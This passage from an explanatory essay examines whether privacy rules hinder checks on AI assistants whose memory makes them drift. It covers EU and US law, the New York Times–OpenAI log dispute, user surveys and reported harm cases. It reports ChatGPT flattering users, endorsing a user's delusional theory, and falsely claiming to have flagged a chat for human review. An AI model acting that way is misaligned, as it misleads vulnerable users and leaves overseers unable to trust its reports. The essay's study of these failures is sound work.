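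If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the act requires its developer to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, a problem much like drift. An assistant that saves notes about its own conversations has this kind of feedback loop, but its weights stay the same, so lawyers could argue about whether it "learns" in the act's sense.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates.

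| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Relevance to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but need not check its memory |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | Logging and monitoring after release |
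| Rules for high-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2028 | The same |

The transparency duties kept their original date, as the law firm Cobalt points out.

A general assistant like Daniel's is usually not high-risk, even when he asks it about remortgaging his house. The duties most relevant to its provider are those for general-purpose models. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies meet them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signatories agree to monitor their most powerful models after release. Possible methods listed in the code include privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, collecting user feedback and rewarding people who find faults.

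So the code treats logging and privacy as compatible, but it doesn't require anyone to log each user's conversations. It also focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and an assistant flattering one investor falls well short of these. A regulator might judge differently if memory made millions of assistants distort their users' beliefs, and aggregate monitoring would be a natural way to detect that.

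The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, so a company can't cite a general duty to monitor as permission to read everything. The European Commission has separately proposed changes to the GDPR, including wording that would clarify that companies can rely on legitimate interests when developing and operating AI. Those changes were still under discussion in July 2026.

### When the customer is a business

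If Daniel's employer supplied his assistant, the employer would normally be the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AI company would be a *processor*, which handles the data on the employer's instructions. A processor that opens the assistant's memory of an employee for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. It may also be breaking its contract.

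The employer would therefore have to authorize a drift check, tell employees about it, and carry out any impact assessment. It couldn't easily rely on their consent, because people may not feel free to refuse their boss. The AI company could make this easier by supplying a test that sends the result only to the employee.

Contractors are often processors too. Under the EDPB's draft, data that are personal for the controller are also personal for its processor, even if the processor can't identify anybody. An AI company therefore can't avoid the GDPR by removing the names from employees' memories and sending them to an outside reviewer who works on its behalf. An independent institute that chose its own purposes could assess from its own position whether the data are personal, so a file that is personal for the company that sent it might be anonymous for the institute.

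### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and its state laws allow more inspection. Virginia and many other states let companies use personal data for internal research to improve or repair their products. California gives people a right to have their data deleted, but makes an exception for finding and fixing errors that impair a product's intended functions. A provider could try to use that exception to keep Daniel's March memory, which would be much harder to justify in Dublin, where the GDPR applies.

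Washington State requires consent for uses of consumer health data beyond what is necessary for the service a person asked for. Federal and state authorities can also act against deceptive claims by companies anywhere in the country. A provider that said nobody reads its users' memories, and then read them to look for drift, would risk enforcement action over that statement even if no law prohibited the reading.

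Some states have begun to require monitoring. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year the total number of times they referred users to crisis services, without including anything that identifies a user. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. Software can detect such thoughts without anyone reading a user's memories.

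Memory may help determine whether these laws apply. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and an assistant that remembers its user is better able to do that. But the laws cover particular dangers, and an assistant could give steadily worse financial advice without triggering either law.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

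A US court can order an AI company to keep chats that its users want deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and along with other news organizations it sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

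By November 2025 that duty had ended for new chats, and OpenAI was fighting the news organisations' demand for 20 million conversations, chosen at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The organisations had first asked for 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from Times articles, or to provide general data about how people had used ChatGPT, but the Times rejected both offers. The court faced much the same choice as the one between reading individual histories and monitoring in aggregate, and it chose the individual histories.

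In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders to produce the 20 million logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) explains that even chats with none of the publishers' text could bear on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Wang had relied on three protections for users: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the material. According to OpenAI, the people with access would be the Times' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired.

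A small sample can still include many people. If there were 20 billion logs, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so somebody with 1,000 conversations had about a 63% chance that at least one was in the sample ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). Removing names probably wouldn't make whole conversations anonymous under the EDPB's draft. Daniel's brother-in-law would recognise a chat about his restaurant and its debts without seeing a name.

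The sample did not cover business customers or developers using OpenAI's models through its API. ChatGPT had no memory feature for most of the two years the sample covered, so the case hasn't shown what would happen if a litigant demanded millions of synthesized profiles.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A provider may therefore have to hand over the histories it keeps and explain why it deleted others.

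OpenAI eventually used the logs in its defence. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). A system like Clio, with a minimum group size of 50, would never have put those 24 cases in a group of their own. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in mid-November that the court had not yet ruled on fair use but would soon take up the question.

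The case is a reason for drift checks to keep as little data as possible. Even a well-intentioned archive of monthly memory copies would give litigants a dated record of what millions of people had confided. Keeping only the monthly scores would reveal much less.

### Which inspections the law allows

Courts and regulators don't appear to have ruled on a check for drift, so the table applies general European rules instead.

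| Inspection | Position under EU law | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read memories without telling users | Barred | How prominent the notice has to be |
| Staff open memories at random, without consent | Probably barred, because a less intrusive test exists and many memories contain health data | Whether a research exemption could ever apply |
| Staff open one memory after a failed test, with the user's explicit consent | Allowed | How to protect other people mentioned in the notes |
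| Software tests every instance and warns only the user | Allowed under conditions, probably including an impact assessment | Whether sensitive notes require a separate consent |
| The provider publishes totals | Allowed if the totals are anonymous and the provider had a legal basis for making them | Whether written summaries like Clio's are anonymous |
| The provider checks a business customer's instances for its own purposes | Barred without a legal basis of its own | How far the customer can authorize it in the contract |
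| The provider keeps deleted notes as a baseline | Usually barred | Whether routine safety checks count as research |

The question about separate consent matters most for automated checks. If a regulator accepted that testing a personalized assistant is part of providing one, the user's original consent might cover a test that reads a note about diabetes, and the provider could check every instance. If not, the provider could test only the memories of users who separately agreed to testing, and any memories it could show contained nothing sensitive.

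## What users and business customers expect to stay confidential

Suppose Daniel's provider meets all its legal obligations before an employee opens his assistant's memory. It has a legal basis, has assessed the risks, and mentions human review in its privacy policy. Daniel could still feel betrayed if he never read the policy and thought of the assistant as a confidant. Surveys suggest that many users are in his position, though the questions don't cover anything quite like a check for drift.

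### What people believe about their chats

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 43% knew none of six basic facts about how AI companies handle chats. At most 57% therefore knew that employees can review conversations, which was one of the six. Only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells a rival private chat service, and PPC Land (2026) notes that DuckDuckGo chose the framing and that its summary states one result more broadly than the question allowed.

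Some people believe they have legal protection that doesn't exist. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports on interviews with 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support. Seven thought that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, covered these conversations. The law covers certain healthcare providers and their business associates, but usually not a general chatbot. Thirteen of the 21 said they never read privacy policies.

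Beliefs about memory are just as mixed. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, all in their late teens or twenties, about features like ChatGPT's memory. Some thought memory lasted for only one conversation, and others thought their chats were used to train the model. A third group thought software summarized their chats and saved the useful points, which is roughly right. Many said they didn't know. A user who thinks memory ends with the conversation can't give meaningful consent to an inspection of it, and has no reason to suspect that notes from earlier chats are affecting the advice they get now.

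### What the providers promise

Providers' privacy promises tend to have safety exceptions, so a user who knows only the main promise will expect more privacy than the provider offers. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or train models, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times case overrode that limit.

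Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that research with Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses any specific individual's behaviour. These promises don't cover safety runs, whose results authorised staff can trace to accounts. A drift check on Daniel's assistant would break the promise about raw conversations if Anthropic called it research, but might be allowed as safety work. Daniel would probably care more about what the employee read than about what Anthropic called the check.

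OpenAI gives blunter advice about memory, asking users on its help page not to enter information they wouldn't want ChatGPT to remember (screenshot taken by Dash and colleagues in January 2026). That is fair warning, but few people who need medical advice can follow it.

### What people say and what they do

Many people doubt that their chatbot conversations will stay private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they answered 40 on average, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

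The mental health interviews suggest that people may share private information because they need help, rather than because they care less about privacy than they say. About half of those participants described professional care as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Five had taken no precautions because they thought precautions were pointless.

Asking people about their habits gives only a rough idea of their behaviour. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 US users recruited through social media and acquaintances. Some said they would adjust their privacy settings, and others were indifferent. Frequent users were more likely to manage their settings.

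In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT's interface to write emails and summarize documents containing personal details. The students didn't know the study was about privacy, and they mostly ignored privacy in the first session. In the second, an on-screen panel flagged names, addresses and similar details before they sent each message, and they took more steps to protect them. The details weren't the students' own, so they had less reason to be careful than they would in real life.

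### Whether a good purpose helps

Tran and colleagues also tested what makes sharing acceptable. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including who received the chats, why, and whether the user had agreed.

The results are discouraging for anyone planning a drift audit. Collecting chats for "studying the risks of AI to society" was rated no higher than collecting them to improve the user's experience, and collecting them for advertising was not rated detectably lower. Ratings also did not detectably differ between university researchers and insurance companies as recipients. Collecting the chats without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100, leaving in personal details lowered it by 2, and failing to anonymize lowered it by 1.4. Asking for consent in advance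 scored only 0.4 points higher than informing people, a difference that could easily be chance.

These effects are small. Even with consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details, the researchers' model predicts a rating of about 41 when a hospital receives the chats to improve users' experience with AI. Ratings below 50 indicate disapproval.

But every story involved sharing chats with another organisation, and none described a provider checking an assistant and reporting back to the assistant's user. Participants were fairly willing (63 out of 100) to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers. Nine of the 21 people in the mental health interviews wanted chatbots to detect sensitive conversations automatically and offer more privacy, which requires software to read what they type. People would probably accept an automated check for their own benefit more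 readily than a human reader, but these studies didn't ask them to choose between the two.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why a lawful inspection can still feel like a betrayal. It holds that the norms of the setting in which somebody shared information govern where that information may go next. A patient expects their doctor to discuss their diabetes with a specialist, but not with their employer.

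Applying the theory means describing a flow of information by five features and comparing it with what people in the setting expect. The fifth feature, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or a duty of secrecy.

| Feature | Daniel asks for advice | An employee reads his notes after a failed test | Software tests a copy and warns only Daniel |
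|---|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Questions about money | Notes on money, and perhaps his health and marriage | A score |
| Subject | Daniel and his brother-in-law | The same | Daniel's assistant |
| Sender | Daniel | The provider | The testing software |
| Recipient | The assistant | A stranger | Daniel |
| Transmission principle | Use it to answer him | Use it to find a fault | Tell nobody else |

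The automated check changes much less. Nissenbaum's theory also allows new flows of information that serve the purpose of the setting better than the old norms did. Daniel wants good advice, so there is a strong case for testing whether he is getting it. That case would no longer hold if the provider used the same score to find gullible customers for an advertiser.

It isn't settled which setting's privacy expectations should apply to a chat with an AI. Participants in a study by Tran and colleagues rated chats as more sensitive than email but less sensitive than phone calls. If the assistant is like a friend, an employee who reads its notes is eavesdropping. If it is more like a clinic, an audit looks normal, because hospitals check records to see whether staff are treating patients properly. But the people who check those records have a duty of confidentiality, while a contractor who rates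 chatbot answers may have only an employment contract.

The survey results only partly fit the theory, under which the recipient and the purpose should have mattered. Perhaps participants didn't believe the stated purposes. In the DuckDuckGo survey, only 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. People who distrust a provider may not be much reassured when it tells them an audit is for their own good, which is an argument for checks they can verify.

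### Lawyers, doctors and trade secrets

Some of what people type into an assistant isn't theirs to disclose. Suppose a lawyer uses an assistant to draft a divorce settlement, and its memory now includes notes about the client's affair. The lawyer owes the client a duty of confidentiality, so the lawyer generally can't agree to an inspection without asking the client. Doctors owe their patients the same duty. The law may therefore protect a note about diabetes that a doctor enters into a hospital's system, but protect it much less if the patient types the same words into a chatbot at home.

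US courts have disagreed about people who consult a chatbot on their own legal problems. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude, as Arshad (2026) reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*. A Texas court found that privilege did protect a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*

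Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so letting an AI provider's staff read it could weaken the owner's claim. Business contracts therefore restrict what the provider may do with the data. This helps explain why Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers.

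A study of consumer chats would therefore miss problems in systems that businesses run, such as the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation that learned to grant refunds too freely. Business customers could run the copied-memory test themselves and share only the counts, but they have little reason to disclose problems with their own assistants, such as a bank's assistant that has begun to flatter borrowers.

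Excluding business accounts doesn't keep business secrets out of the data. In a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, 43% said they share sensitive workplace information with AI tools, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. KQ2 reports a law firm's survey in which only 35.6% of workers knew that putting confidential company information into a personal AI account can be illegal. A reviewer who opens a consumer's memory may therefore find the secrets of an employer that never agreed to the review.

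### Altman's AI privilege

Sam Altman wants the law to protect some AI conversations as it protects conversations with doctors and lawyers. He told reporters in 2025 that people "pour their heart out" to ChatGPT about medical problems, which convinced him that "AI privilege" was very important. He argued that if an AI can give better medical or legal advice than a professional, its users should have the same protection for the same reason. Axios reported that OpenAI was then receiving only a double-digit number of law enforcement demands a year, though the number was growing. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 US cases in two years that used chatbot histories as evidence.

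A legal privilege for AI chats would limit what courts and police can demand, but it wouldn't by itself stop a provider's staff from reading the chats. It could still discourage inspection, because privilege usually depends on keeping a conversation confidential. If employees routinely opened users' memories, an opponent in court could argue that the conversations were never confidential.

One good objection to the proposal is that doctors and lawyers get special treatment partly because they accept special duties. They need a licence, they can lose it, and they sometimes have to break a confidence to prevent serious harm. Altman bases his argument on the quality of the advice, but giving good advice doesn't create any of those duties.

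A privilege could also hide evidence against the AI company. PPC Land describes a June 2026 wrongful death complaint against OpenAI that draws on chat logs and alleges that ChatGPT's memory features were a product defect. Users and their heirs could waive the privilege and bring such a case if it belonged to them, but if the company could invoke it, the company might keep the best evidence of drift out of court.

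The scope of the privilege would also be hard to define. Daniel's questions about the restaurant are neither medical nor legal, but his assistant keeps them in the same memory as notes about his diabetes. If a court demanded the notes on the investment, someone would have to read both those and the medical notes to separate them.

### Whether inspection would spoil its own evidence

People who know that somebody may read their chats might confide less, which lawyers call a chilling effect, and this would leave inspectors with an unrepresentative record. The problem is slightly different for drift, because Daniel can't hide something from the inspectors without also hiding it from the assistant. If he stops mentioning the restaurant, his notes on it can't distort the advice any further. But he may take the question to another assistant that nobody checks, and the provider would record an improvement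 while the drift continued elsewhere.

Some people choose which AI assistant to use for sensitive subjects partly on the basis of privacy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) quotes a participant who uses Claude almost exclusively for mental health and wellness, citing ChatGPT's reputation and Anthropic's better privacy protections.

Others withhold or disguise details, as 10 of 21 people did in the mental health interviews. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. An inspector might mistake the resulting notes for fiction. Leaving out names hinders inspection much less, since an inspector can test Daniel's assistant without knowing his brother-in-law's name.

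Reminders seem to encourage such precautions. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a privacy panel had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious, and one had started "removing or faking" private data. However, in a survey summarized in *PrivacySIM* (2026), even people who knew a lot about what chatbots in group chats could read typically kept using them.

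The closest thing to an experiment on monitoring tested memory instead. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 people talked to a chatbot on two days. The chatbot told half of them that it was a stranger who would forget the conversation, and the rest that it was a companion who would remember it. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). This difference disappeared when the first conversation was about hobbies.

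Participants rated themselves about equally honest with the companion and the stranger. Their answers to the emotional questions averaged 73 words with the companion and 86 with the stranger. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an important one, since the results are compatible with anything from 30 fewer words with the companion to 3 more. A chatbot that remembers conversations is also much less alarming than an employee who reads them, so the chilling effect of inspection remains largely unmeasured.

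A provider could measure it with a randomized trial.

1. Invite users to join, and randomly vary what the invitation says about the check. Some invitations would describe software that warns only the user, and others would add that an employee may read the relevant notes after a failed test.
2. Record how many people accept each version. This measures what people do when asked, not just what they say in a survey.
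3. Separately, recruit volunteers who agree to accept either arrangement or no check at all, and assign them at random.
4. Have software on their own devices count how often they discuss health, money or relationships, and how often they use temporary chats. It would release only the counts.

The third step matters because a study that requires consent to one kind of reading excludes the people who refuse. *Safety Nudges* (2026) has unusually clear consent wording, under which researchers will receive participants' chatbot conversations and may publish anonymized snippets. But this wording is among the eligibility questions, so the study can't show how people who refused would have behaved.

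If 40% of users normally discuss a sensitive subject in a given month, and the possibility of a human reader cuts this to 35%, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even the group with no drift check might hold back, because counting is also a form of monitoring. To estimate this effect, the researchers could ask volunteers at the end of the trial to run the same counts on chats from before they had heard of the study.

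## Whether privacy has hidden drift in practice

Daniel and his assistant are invented. The best-documented real cases of assistants changing for the worse mostly involve ChatGPT in 2025, and OpenAI could generally have read those conversations. Privacy therefore explains less of what OpenAI missed than one might expect, though it did limit what outsiders could learn.

If privacy kept providers from looking, the missed cases should be ones where the provider had no readable copy of the data, or where a privacy rule stopped it from using the copy it had. If instead nobody looked, or nobody had built a test for drift, we should find warning signs that the provider already had and didn't act on.

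### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

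Privacy didn't hide this change. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. A few expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably rewarded agreeable answers. Users' preference for agreement may therefore have helped cause the sycophancy and then made the update look like an improvement.

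This wasn't drift in the sense used here, because the weights had changed for everybody. But OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. These could both be true if memory has a small average effect and a large effect on a few people. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so it may not have gathered much evidence either way. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already admitted that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

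### Allan Brooks's three weeks

OpenAI caught the problem with its April update in three days, but one man's trouble with ChatGPT in May lasted about three weeks, and he had to end it himself.

Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like emails and recipes. Then he asked it to explain pi. Over the next three weeks and 300 hours, its answers persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, one that could break the encryption protecting global payments. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time. He stopped believing the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero.

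Asking Gemini was a crude way of comparing answers with and without memory, since Gemini didn't have months of history with him. But Gemini is also a different model, so we can't tell from its answer whether the problem came from GPT-4o, the history, or both.

The lawyers blame memory among other things. OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, and they allege that ChatGPT used stored details about Brooks to keep him engaged. The timing is consistent with this. It also rules out the April 25 update as the direct cause, because OpenAI had withdrawn it before he asked about pi, though the older GPT-4o could flatter people too. But a long conversation might have had the same effect without any saved memory. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes a single conversation of more than a million words, while the lawyers quote from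 several. To separate the two effects, a tester would need Brooks's memory state from that May and the version of GPT-4o he was using, which OpenAI has since retired.

We know this because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats using classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released earlier that year. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety work. I wouldn't read much into these percentages without the same figures for ordinary users, since a chatbot helping someone plan a dinner may also agree with nearly everything.

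Brooks's own reports are stronger evidence, because privacy can't explain why OpenAI failed to act on text he had sent in himself. He wrote to OpenAI support repeatedly, described the harm and enclosed excerpts from the chats. According to Adler, the replies were largely generic or beside the point, and included advice on personalization settings. ChatGPT also falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review. The claim was so convincing that Adler asked OpenAI whether the model had gained that ability, which it hadn't.

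### Nineteen donated logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Software labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic.

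These people's beliefs seem to have persisted from one conversation to the next. The participants averaged about 250 conversations each, and half of all the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. ChatGPT's memory may account for some of this persistence, but users also carried material over themselves. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations. A drift check that loaded only the provider's saved notes would miss text that users paste in themselves.

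The study can't show how much memory contributed. The software assessed each message with only the previous three as context, which is enough to count flattery but not to track a slow change over months.

The later *DelusionEval* (2026) gives newer chatbots 589 conversation histories from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals, and checks the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour associated with the spirals. Current chatbots still show these behaviours. The study compares their replies with the original chatbot's rather than with those of the same model starting afresh, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the history. But it does show that 18 willing people are enough to build a test from real histories.

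### Lawsuits that blame memory

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, naming "persistent memory" among the features they say made GPT-4o harmful. Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, counts more than 20 suits over harm linked to ChatGPT. In one, the family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT's expanded memory stored and used personal information to create deeper intimacy. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026 and expects them to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

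Much of the public case against memory rests on timing. Harrison Dupré spoke to a man whose wife came to believe that she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He had talked with another husband in the same position, and both marriages had begun to break down after the April memory upgrade. But the sycophantic update came only two weeks after that upgrade, so we can't tell from the dates which of them mattered. Futurism's *Reality Break* describes a man named Jacquez who says he was already in active psychosis when the memory upgrade arrived, so it came too late to be the original cause, though it could still have made him worse.

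Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* raises the more general doubt about whether chatbots drive people mad or merely attract the attention of people who were already unwell. The lawsuits can't settle that question, but they may bring out the memory records and internal alerts that outsiders lack.

Two of the suits bear on whether OpenAI could see what was happening. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times. In the other suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the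 next day, which included a chat titled "Violence list expansion", and restored it (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If these allegations are true, OpenAI's software scanned both users' chats and its staff read some of the second user's. Neither suit mentions an alert about what ChatGPT was doing to the users, only alerts about what the users were doing.

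The case most like drift is much less serious. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. He told The Wall Street Journal that for weeks and months afterwards, it kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage. This looks like a lasting change caused by memory, which the developer presumably didn't want, and it came to light because it annoyed him.

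### Which explanation fits

| Case | Did memory contribute? | Could OpenAI read the record? | How it came to light | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters everyone, April 2025 | In some cases, according to OpenAI | Yes | Usage data and user feedback | No launch test for sycophancy |
| ChatGPT endorses Brooks's theory | Alleged, but the long conversation may be enough | Yes, and he sent in excerpts | He asked another chatbot, then shared his logs | Nobody acted on the reports |
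| The 19 donated logs | Possibly; users also carried notes by hand | Generally yes, for the ChatGPT chats | Users and families came forward | Probably no test, but OpenAI's side is unknown |
| The Raine and Doe suits | Not established | Yes, and allegedly it flagged both users | The lawsuits | Alerts about the user, with too little done about them (alleged) |
| ChatGPT keeps returning to a divorce | Probably | Yes | The user told a newspaper | No test for drift |

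None of these cases fits the privacy explanation well, and OpenAI's later changes also count against it. OpenAI responded to the April failure by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and by February 2026 it had evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. Neither the tests nor the evaluations required more access to users' chats.

OpenAI's own statistics also show that it could examine users' conversations. According to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Software must have examined a great many conversations to produce this figure. But the figure counts distressed users, many of whom would have been unwell anyway, and doesn't measure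 how many assistants had changed. The labels are probably rough, too, since Moore and colleagues confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that their own software had marked as violent thoughts.

The best evidence for the privacy explanation comes from Anthropic, where privacy restrictions kept Sharma and colleagues from following the same users over time. That prevented a provider's own researchers from looking for something close to drift, though it is unknown whether they would have found any.

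Privacy has also limited what outsiders can see. Moore and colleagues had to recruit participants through a survey, a support group and journalists, while OpenAI held the chats of everyone they hoped to reach. They want companies to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. That would help, but a repository can contain only what the company's monitoring has detected, so it probably wouldn't include an assistant that slowly becomes too enthusiastic about a restaurant.

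### What silence can and can't show

Nearly all the known cases are dramatic, because cases get into the newspapers or the courts after a death, a breakdown or a ruined marriage. Daniel is pleased with his assistant, so his case would appear in neither. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their sample has no unaffected users for comparison.

We can learn little about how many instances have drifted from the absence of public cases. Suppose 80,000 instances have drifted quietly, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up in a news story or a lawsuit. We would expect 0.8 public cases, with a 45% chance of none ($e^{-0.8}$). If only 8,000 had drifted, the chance of none would be 92%. The absence of cases therefore favours the smaller number by only about two to one, which is weak evidence of safety, and it is no evidence that harm is going on unseen.

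A lack of reported cases from a fully encrypted service would be even weaker evidence that users weren't drifting. Its operator couldn't flag a user like Raine, review an account like the one in Doe's suit, or estimate how many users show signs of psychosis. Courts and families couldn't read the logs without the key. Users could still publish their own conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, had posted hours of videos of his ChatGPT conversations on YouTube, which encryption wouldn't have prevented. But if a user never noticed a problem, or died without sharing anything, there would be no case record to examine.

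Defenders of encryption can fairly reply that readable records did little for Brooks, who gave up his privacy and got generic emails in return. His case is a good reason to doubt that access alone protects anyone, but the April update is a partial counterexample, because usage data helped OpenAI withdraw it within days.

### A panel of consenting users

Deciding between the two explanations would take a group of users whose instances researchers test repeatedly, starting before anything has gone wrong.

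1. The provider invites a random sample of users, and 3,000 agree to take part.
2. Each month, software runs the copied-memory test on every participant's instance, using the newest copy, the oldest copy and no memory.
3. The provider records which participants its ordinary monitoring has flagged, without seeing the test results.
4. When an instance fails, trained readers examine its notes and chats, mixed in with those of instances that passed. They don't know which are which.

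The fourth step separates the explanations. If the readers recognise drifted instances that ordinary monitoring had missed, limits on reading have been hiding drift, and privacy may be the cause. If the readers miss them too, more access wouldn't have helped, and the provider needed the test instead. The experiments in which harmless notes about hiking weakened a model's refusals suggest that readers would miss quite a few drifted instances.

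The panel could also settle the argument about memory that the dates in April 2025 did not settle. Half the participants, chosen at random, would keep memory switched off for six months. Both halves would use the same model and should include similar numbers of vulnerable people, so memory would probably explain a difference in how the assistants behaved or how the people fared.

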